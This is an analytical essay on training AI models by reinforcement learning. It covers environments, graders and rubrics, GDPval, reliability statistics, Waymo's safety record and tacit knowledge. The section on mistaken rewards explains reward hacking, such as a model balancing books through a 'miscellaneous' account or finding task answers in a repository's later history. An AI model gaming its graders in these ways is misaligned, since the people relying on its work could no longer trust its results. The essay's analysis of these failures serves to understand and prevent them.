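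Faults in the environment add up in the same way. If a bug makes one action in a thousand fail, about 5 per cent of 50-action attempts will include a failure, which is roughly Auriel W's limit. For 500-action attempts the figure is 39 per cent, so software that is good enough for short tasks can be too unreliable for long ones.

The builder also has to keep more details consistent. When Xiaomi's system generates a workplace, a reviewing model checks that names, totals and dates agree across all the files and databases, since a long task may depend on any of them. A single score at the end also gives little information about which of several hundred steps went wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but that requires a grader that can judge unfinished work.

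Long attempts slow training as well. In Reflection's run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes and 2 per cent took more than an hour. About one training step in five included at least one attempt that had lasted over six hours. Reflection let training continue while slow attempts finished, and discarded any that missed a deadline.

### How developers now build at scale

Reflection began with several million tasks from public collections, vendors and its own software, and kept nearly one million. It found vendors' tasks good but expensive, while public collections needed heavy filtering. Its final run included over 100 million attempts, about 100 per task. Reflection required that, for each command-line task, a script containing the reference solution pass all five times and a script that did nothing fail all five times. Xiaomi reruns the tests on its programming tasks eight times to catch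 unstable ones.

Small ambiguities can also spoil a task. A model graded the answers to Reflection's science questions, and if the stored answer was 3.5 metres per second, it might accept or reject 3.51. As a result, the same reasoning sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Reflection rewrote such questions to state the units and precision.

AI systems now do much of the work of building environments, and the number of software environments has grown quickly. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 environments from real programming issues, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) over 100,000, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) about 800,000 tasks. For professional work outside programming, Xiaomi reports thousands of environments. The companies count differently, but a gap is to be expected because accountants have published nothing like the millions of repairs with tests attached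 that programmers have.

Training on some tasks may also improve a model's performance on others. Reflection's model practised no web search in the first 83 per cent of its run, yet its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27 and 83 per cent marks. Reflection still built search tasks for the last part of the run.

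## Tasks whose results are hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and for much professional work a grader is harder to supply than an environment. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's computer-vision team, argues that the ability to score attempts largely determines which tasks AI automates first. In a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he writes that programmers could once automate a task only if they could write out the steps. With neural networks, they specify an objective and training searches for a program that meets it. Karpathy concludes that the best predictor of automation is now whether a model can practise the task. The environment has to be resettable so the model can start again, efficient enough to allow many attempts, and "rewardable", meaning that software can score each one.

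According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy made the same argument in 2026 to explain why models that are very good at code and mathematics can give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

One objection is that mathematics and code also have huge public records, so it is unclear how much checking contributed to their rapid progress. Owen and Bye's experiment on AI research showed that an automatic score is not sufficient. People can also make a task easier to check, as engineers do when they copy an accounting system and write a grader for it. If they can do that for most office work, Karpathy's rule mainly predicts which tasks somebody will pay to make checkable.

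### Six kinds of grader

The table lists graders roughly from most to least reliable. A grader is reliable if it gives the correct verdict every time on the question it tests.

| Grader | Main cost | Time to a score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, checked by software | Stating the goal in a formal language | Seconds to minutes | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
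| Unit tests | Writing tests for each task | Seconds to minutes | Faults that no test covers get through |
| Reference answer | Solving each task once | Seconds | A correct answer in another form fails |
| Written rubric, scored by a model | Writing criteria for each task | Seconds to minutes | The model misjudges, or the criteria miss something |
| Expert judgement | An expert's time for every attempt | Minutes to hours | Experts disagree |
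| Real-world outcome | Real losses when an attempt fails | Days to years | Luck and other people affect the result |

A proof checker almost never makes a mistake, but it only checks a program against its written specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. At the other end of the table, the price a house fetches is what the seller cares about, but a good estate agent can have a bad month. Checks lower in the table usually measure something closer to what the client wants and give noisier results. Many outcomes also arrive too late to train on, which the next section discusses.

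Unit tests can take a lot of expert time to write outside programming. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose *CUA-GYM* project trains models to operate software, estimate that an expert needs hours to write one task with its starting files and grader. Tests also leave out qualities that matter. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs pass the same tests, though some are much better designed.

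### When most rewards are mistakes

Suppose a model attempts the wholesaler's invoice task 10,000 times and gets it right 100 times, or 1 per cent. The grader passes all 100 correct attempts, but it also wrongly passes 2 per cent of the other 9,900, or 198. Of the 298 attempts that earn a reward, 66 per cent are wrong.

Extra compute does not improve this ratio, because ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many rewards for both correct and wrong attempts. To cut the share of rewards going to wrong attempts to 10 per cent, the grader could pass only about one wrong attempt in 900. If the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, only 15 per cent of the original grader's rewards would go to wrong attempts. Harder tasks therefore need more accurate graders, but accurate graders tend to be harder to write for those tasks.

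The damage depends on what the wrongly passed attempts have in common. If the grader errs at random, a correct attempt passes every time and an incorrect one only once in 50, so training slowly moves the model towards correct work. But suppose all 198 bad attempts made the books balance by posting the unexplained difference to a "miscellaneous" account. That trick passes whenever the model uses it, so training reinforces it about twice as often as correct work. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

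Builders rarely remove these loopholes in one go. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations". A researcher described a model finding the answer to a programming task in the repository's later history. One reason for the difficulty is that a short trial will probably miss a rare loophole. If a model uses a loophole once in 10,000 attempts, a trial of 256 attempts has a 2.5 per cent chance of revealing it. A training run of 100 million attempts, the size of Reflection's, would hit the loophole about 10,000 times if all the tasks shared it, and would reinforce it each time the attempt using it outscored the rest of its group. Once the builder closes that loophole, the next easiest one becomes the most rewarding, and a more capable model may find some that the last model could not.

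Graders also need fixing when no model is training against them. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, announced a new grading process for one of its customer-service tests because the old one mis-scored some attempts that recovered from a setback. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors and ambiguities in an answer key and stopped another test from failing code that was slow but correct.

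### Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task. In the usual procedure, an expert writes down what a good answer should contain and which mistakes it should avoid, and gives each criterion a weight. A language model acting as judge then reads an attempt and decides whether it meets each criterion. Software adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total:

score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

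Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not.

One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the weights from one version of the paper's method to two invented answers. Answer A recommends all 780 units. Answer B consists of the words "about 150 units over four hours".

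| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the arithmetic, then the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Notes that the case is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | yes | no |
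| Warns of the risk of overcorrecting | 0.9 | no | no |
| Score | 5.3 in total | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The answer that recommends five times the safe dose scores twice as high as the one that gives the correct dose. Training would reinforce the overdose recommendation if the other answers in its group were sparse enough to score lower.

Test designers avoid this by making some criteria compulsory. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a programming test that gives zero to any attempt that fails a "blocking" check, and a document test that gives credit only for meeting every criterion. Such strict scoring has a drawback in training. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that when the firm launched AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, in June 2026, the best model met every criterion on only 3 per cent of tasks. If a developer rewarded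 only perfect work from a model with that success rate, most groups of attempts would probably contain no success to learn from.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics can be used to train models, not only to grade them. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and, because expert rubrics were scarce, had stronger models write a rubric for each question from its reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Training worked better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark out of ten than when the score was a sum of fixed weights for the criteria.

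On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the rubric-trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's mark out of ten without any rubric. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7 per cent. The smaller figure may be the better guide, because GPT-4o-mini marked both the training attempts and the HealthBench answers. Some of the 31 per cent could come from learning to write answers that this judge marks highly, which would not help on a multiple-choice test.

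A further experiment on HealthBench questions separated the effects of the rubric, the reference answer and the rubric's author.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
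| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those written by a model that had an expert-approved answer to work from. Using a model makes rubrics cheaper to write, but someone who knows the field still has to produce a good answer to each question. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

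Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when its final answer is correct.

### Expert judgement at scale: GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests of AI on work that needs an expert to judge it. It covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. In one, an audio technician has to produce a one-page stage plan for a five-piece band, with every microphone and loudspeaker labelled. The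 average task takes a professional about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, the researchers showed other professionals in the same occupation the request and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human, and asked them to rank the work. The blinding was imperfect because Claude models often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. At an hour per attempt, one expert working full time would need about 12 years to grade the 25,000 attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps.

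The researchers also trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent between two experts. Random guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time, so the model came close to the human level mainly because experts often disagree. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed internet access or software that it lacked.

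In the 2025 results, experts rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. These tasks have no automatic check, so the rapid rise counts against any strict version of Karpathy's rule. Some of the improvement may still have come from details that software can check. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and a prompt telling it to inspect its pages before submitting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

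More recent figures come from a version that Artificial Analysis runs with AI models as judges. It reports Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human professionals at 1,000 and put GPT-5.5 at 1,531 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,818. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a rating of 1,748 on the same test for the company's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* now has Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead at 1,866, but its scale is anchored to another AI model, so that figure does not directly measure the distance from human professionals.

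On the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5's lead of 531 points means it should beat the human professional about 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported 84.9 per cent for the same model, even with ties counted in its favour. The gap is what one would expect if AI judges rate AI work more favourably than people do, but it doesn't measure that bias alone, because the two tests also gave the model different tools and pooled the comparisons differently.

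GDPval also excludes tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, private personal data, a company's own software or talking to other people. Its prompts give the full context, whereas in a real job it often takes effort to find out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. AA-Briefcase is closer to a real job because it scatters requirements across hundreds of emails, messages and files, but like GDPval it does not let the model ask the client questions. At its launch, the stronger models met about 55 per cent of criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40 per cent of those that needed five or more files.

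Checking also limits how much time a trained model saves. GPT-5 completed the GDPval tasks 90 times faster than the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review each piece of work. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the job whenever the result falls short, the process is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Even if every attempt were acceptable, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to 3.7 times, unless people learned to trust the model enough to check only a sample.

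### Models as judges

A defender of the threshold view can reply that grading is also a task, and that models get better at it as compute grows. Judging a report is often easier than writing one, so a model might be able to judge some kinds of work competently before it can do them well.

This has largely happened for simple marking. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched from three older models to a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, for comparing answers with a key. It chose Luna for its agreement with human judgement. Most evaluated models' overall scores changed by less than a point, which suggests that the older judges were already adequate. Good criteria also reduce the need for a strong judge. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric made judges of every size agree more often with physicians' preferences, and that the smallest judges improved most.

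Scoring open-ended work is harder. The GDPval grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Artificial Analysis therefore uses judges from three companies for AA-Briefcase.

Average agreement with people is also a weak guide to whether a judge is safe to train on, because training pushes a model towards the cases where the judge is wrong. Wang and colleagues report that rewards from models judging screenshots are noisy enough to destabilise training. They instead had AI agents write grading programs, which give the same verdict each time and which people can read and correct. One agent built the finished state of each task, and another wrote the grader without seeing how the first had built it, because a single agent doing both tends to check its construction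 steps instead of the result. Training on these tasks raised a smaller model's score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, from 54.5 to 62.1 per cent, and a larger model's from 62.2 to 72.6.

There is real evidence that model judges can train other models on open-ended work, but it comes from small experiments. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight processors. A frontier developer would train a far more capable model on far more attempts, which would give it many more chances to find answers that the judge wrongly rewards.

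Their results also show that access to expert answers raised scores more than using a stronger model did. Without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o, the best model in that setting, led to a HealthBench score of 34.2 per cent, and those written by the weaker o3-mini led to 32.4 per cent. With reference answers, o3-mini's rubrics led to 35.9 per cent. Similarly, even a better judge could not detect the telephone rebate from the wholesaler's ledger alone.

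## Rare events and slow feedback

The real-world outcome is often the measure of quality that a client cares about most, but it can come years after the work, and the worst failures can be so rare that none occurs in a normal trial. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people, because long experience makes some professionals excellent judges and leaves others no better than beginners.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning settings, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or biased. His example of a kind setting, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is the work of a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current information, and learns by the next evening whether it rained. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) repeats one of his examples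 of a wicked setting. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands, so the prompt feedback seemed to prove him right.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professional intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition works. They agreed that people develop real skill only when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and people get enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Skill is possible even when chance affects the outcome. Poker players, for example, can learn to spot good bets even though any one bet may lose.

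Long-range political forecasting lacks cues that reliably predict outcomes. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict. Picking shares is similar, since the price already reflects any public information that would help. An AI model has the same public information, so more training would not supply the missing cues. Slow feedback makes the problem worse. In ten years a weather forecaster can check about 3,650 daily forecasts, while someone who predicts events ten years ahead can check only the first.

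A single job can contain both kinds of setting. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors who are good at checking what customers owe may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is uneven in this way.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a task with probability *F* each time, independently. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

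(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *F* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a model handles the wholesaler's 100 difficult invoices for a month without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 3 per cent, or three wrong postings a month. A year of 1,200 invoices with no known mistakes would lower the bound to 0.25 per cent, but only if somebody would have noticed a mistake by then.

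Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If nobody died, the record would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Stronger claims take far more driving, as their figures show. All these calculations assume 95 per cent confidence.

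| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20 per cent better than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

The human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched the drivers of that year would have been much less safe than the drivers of 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

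### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has since collected most of its evidence after release, with paying passengers on board. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes with serious injury or death, the reduction is 95 per cent. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes instead of about 1,024, and 3 serious ones instead of 58, and chance cannot plausibly explain differences that large.

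The size of the gap depends partly on how complete the human records are. US regulators estimate that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for this. Without the correction, its 82 per cent advantage would still be about 74 per cent.

Deaths are harder to assess. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. That distance was just short of the 275 million miles required even with no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not yet driven enough to compare their rate with that of human drivers.

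This is changing quickly as Waymo's fleet grows. The company now has 4,488 cars. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in under four months, although 11 billion would still take more than 11 years. Real taxis would take longer because they stop to charge and wait for passengers.

The human comparison covers only surface streets, since Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide because of incidents in May 2026 and gradually brought them back from late July, according to Sataua (2026) in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs.

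The mistake recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. A DMV spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the "recurring incursions" had come after restrictions and corrective action in May. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for traffic directed by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Both cover the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

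Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. A car could therefore have an excellent average record and still be dangerous to road workers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written books on the safety of such systems, made a similar point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list. He argued that people also care about concentrations of risk and negligent driving, whatever the net failure rate.

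### Learning a rare case and proving competence

A system may need only a few examples to learn a rare case. Once a self-driving car has driven into a road closure, engineers have recordings from all its sensors. They can stage similar closures on a test track or simulate them, and train the software until it handles them.

To show that the software can handle road closures in general, developers need to test it on new ones, usually far more than it trained on. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without an error.

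Those encounters would also have to differ from one another, because the 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as the three near Burlingame may have done. They also tend to succeed in the same places, so a hundred cars passing one closure safely is closer to one test than to a hundred.

A fix also complicates the count, because it changes the software whose record the company was building up. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles. Waymo replies that researchers have long pooled different versions of a safety technology, and that splitting its miles by release would leave too few for each. It assesses new releases separately, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence,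 that the system is safe enough. This is sensible, but it means the evidence for the newest software comes largely from tests and reasoning at first, and only later from its record on the road.

Most office tasks need much less proof of reliability than tasks where a single failure can kill someone or ruin a company. If a model puts a freight charge in the wrong account, a colleague can move it, so a wholesaler may accept an error rate that it can verify with a few hundred invoices.

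### A lender that waits three years

Slow outcomes cause a separate problem. A hypothetical lender makes 2,000 three-year loans a year to small firms, and 3 per cent of borrowers default. Each year's lending leads to 60 defaults, but the lender does not have the full count until three years after that year's last loan.

By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a default rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 defaults. The lender makes enough loans for that in 19 months, then has to wait to see which ones default. But a useful model has to learn how different borrowers behave. If one loan in ten goes to a restaurant, restaurants produce only six defaults a year, and the lender needs 16 years of lending to estimate their default rate as precisely.

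Suppose the lender wants to know whether an AI system can cut defaults from 3 to 2.4 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, it needs about 4,100 loans, which would take two years to make and three more to observe. This calculation assumes the old method would still have a 3 per cent default rate, although a recession could raise it during the trial. A fairer test would have the old method and the new system each choose about 9,000 loans over the same period, and would take 12 years.

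A bank that makes a million such loans a year could make 4,100 in a day and a half, but it would still wait three years for the last result. Higher volume therefore makes it easier to collect examples of rare outcomes, but neither volume nor extra compute shortens the wait for slow ones.

Drug developers can face both rare events and slow feedback. Measuring whether patients survive for five years takes five years. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 under the 3/*n* rule, which would mean 1,000 cases once a million people had taken the drug.

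Slow feedback also hinders the people an AI system might replace. Kahneman and Klein describe the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies comparing professional judgement, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending more accurately in almost every case, although the professionals had more information. One reason is that people judge the same case differently on different days. An AI system with only modest accuracy might therefore outperform a loan officer. The lender would still have to wait to find out, but it might reasonably adopt the system before then, especially if mistakes cost no more than they do now.

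### Pooled cases and old records

Firms can collect rare cases faster by pooling their data. If ten lenders like the one above shared their loans, they would have 4,100 in about ten weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, often combines data from several carmakers to measure the effect of automatic braking or lane-keeping.

The pooled result is an average, though, so it can mask one manufacturer's faulty version. Results also depend on local conditions. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, where the human rate is 2.7 times that of Los Angeles. A company starting in a third city would not know which figure to expect. Rivals also have reasons not to share their driving data, which a later section discusses.

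Historical records avoid the wait because the outcomes are already known. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But crash records cover only situations in which human drivers crashed, and might include nothing like the closure near Burlingame.

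The lender's old files are also selective because they show whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected ones would have. If past loan officers turned away nearly all new restaurants, the few they accepted were probably unusually strong, and a model trained on the files could be far too optimistic about other new restaurants. The lender could fill the gap by approving some applicants at random, but it would lose money on many of them and wait three years to learn the results.

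Old records can also reveal the outcome that a model is supposed to predict. A column for the date of the last reminder letter can do this, because staff may send such letters only to borrowers who are already in trouble. With a language model, the leak can be harder to spot, because the training text may mention a borrower's bankruptcy. The two newer models in Owen and Bye's test of AI research had a similar advantage. A developer can reduce the risk by testing only on outcomes that came after the model's training data ended, but for three-year loans that means waiting for the outcomes again.

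Conditions may also have changed since the records began. Loans from years of low interest rates are a poor guide to how loans will perform when rates double. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes later work by Hogarth and colleagues that distinguishes the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they learned. An environment is kind when the two settings match closely, and old records don't provide that match if conditions have changed.

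### Early signals and human help

A proxy is an early measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Waymo uses injury crashes and airbag deployments as proxies for deaths until it has enough miles to study deaths directly. Both have fallen by 82 per cent, which gives it some reason for confidence. But injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 per cent, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Freeways have no ordinary intersections, so the overall reduction may not carry over to them. The closure incidents also did not show up in crash counts.

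The lender could use missed payments in the first three months as its proxy. This is a sensible warning sign but a riskier training signal. A model rewarded for early payments could learn to favour loans with tiny opening instalments, whose borrowers all look reliable until the large instalments fall due. Like the physician with unwashed hands, the lender could also cause the outcome it predicts. If it charges more to borrowers whom the model rates as risky, some will default because of the higher charge, and the records will seem to confirm the rating.

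The remaining option is to have the system ask a person when it is unsure. Waymo's cars can contact remote staff for help interpreting an unusual scene, and the company credits this with helping it expand safely. Reimer cites the same staff as a reason not to call the cars autonomous. Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, so if one ride in a hundred needed help, staff would still answer more than 5,000 calls a week.

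The system also has to recognise when it needs help. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a situation is abnormal as a mark of genuine expertise, and they warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not call for help. Referring a case to a person works best when the case is rare for the machine but familiar to the person, such as a police officer's hand signals. It helps a lender less, because even the most experienced loan officer has to wait as long as the model does to find out whether a restaurant can repay.

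## Tacit knowledge and learning by apprenticeship

Unlike the loan officer, experienced people in many other jobs know what to do but cannot fully explain it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a friend in a crowd, for example, without being able to list the features they went by. New staff usually pick up such knowledge by working beside someone who has it. A model needs either a record of expert work that contains the knowledge or a way to learn it in the workplace, as an apprentice does.

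### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things, which usually occur together and feel alike to a learner. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls knowledge *relational* if it goes unspoken for no deep reason, as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise that the other person needs telling. The wholesaler's telephone rebate is relational, since the director could explain it in a sentence.

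A recording captures relational knowledge only if the unspoken fact is visible. Film of a laboratory bench would show how high a part is mounted, even if the scientist has never thought to mention it. Film of the wholesaler's screens would show an employee paying the extra 2 per cent every month, but not the agreement behind it.

*Somatic* knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle put it into words. A recording of such a skill has to capture the right signals. Video of a baker kneading dough, for example, leaves out the resistance the baker feels. A machine also has a different body, so it may need a different skill. Engineers have built robots that balance on a bicycle using sensors and control equations, without imitating a human rider.

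*Collective* knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins concludes that machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. The wholesaler's employees make a similar judgement when they overlook a small overcharge from a supplier the firm has used for thirty years. Collins sees no foreseeable way to make collective knowledge explicit.

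Language models complicate that view. Nobody has written down all the rules for declining an invitation politely, yet models learned to do it from a community's ordinary writing. Collins may be right that nobody can state the rules, but a machine might still learn to apply them. The amount of writing matters, however. Millions of people have declined invitations in writing, while a small firm's habits may be recorded in only a few dozen emails and can change after the training data end.

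### Copying a laser and a bomb

The best-known evidence that written instructions fall short comes from attempts to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that helped pass on the technique. The equipment was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

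Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a team with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

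The experts did not always know which details mattered. One team passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

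Collins acknowledges that he chose a case that suited his argument, because the field was new and experimental skill is easy to observe. Secrecy also explains some of the failures. Rival laboratories often answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and the early articles served mainly to claim priority. An American group set out to build a laser from a later article that gave scale drawings and part numbers, but telephoned its authors first. In his later work, Collins says that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that it could in principle have been made explicit. The study is good evidence that documents about a new technique omit things a newcomer needs, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have written them down.

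MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. According to their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

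Those delays have more than one possible cause. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and nobody can say exactly how much time missing know-how added. MacKenzie and Spinardi also rely on interviews with American designers, who insisted that computer simulations had not removed the need for human judgement, though designers have some interest in saying so. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, though only on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

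Both histories suggest that skilled people can often rediscover knowledge that nobody passed on to them, but that they need time and somewhere to try and fail. Similarly, in Owen and Bye's test, having a paper's full text was not enough for Claude Fable 5 to match the paper's result.

### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to explain which work computers had taken over. Programmers had to write out every step, so computers took over routine calculation and record-keeping. Tasks such as cooking and persuading stayed with people, who could do them but could not state the steps. In 2014 Autor called this Polanyi's paradox.

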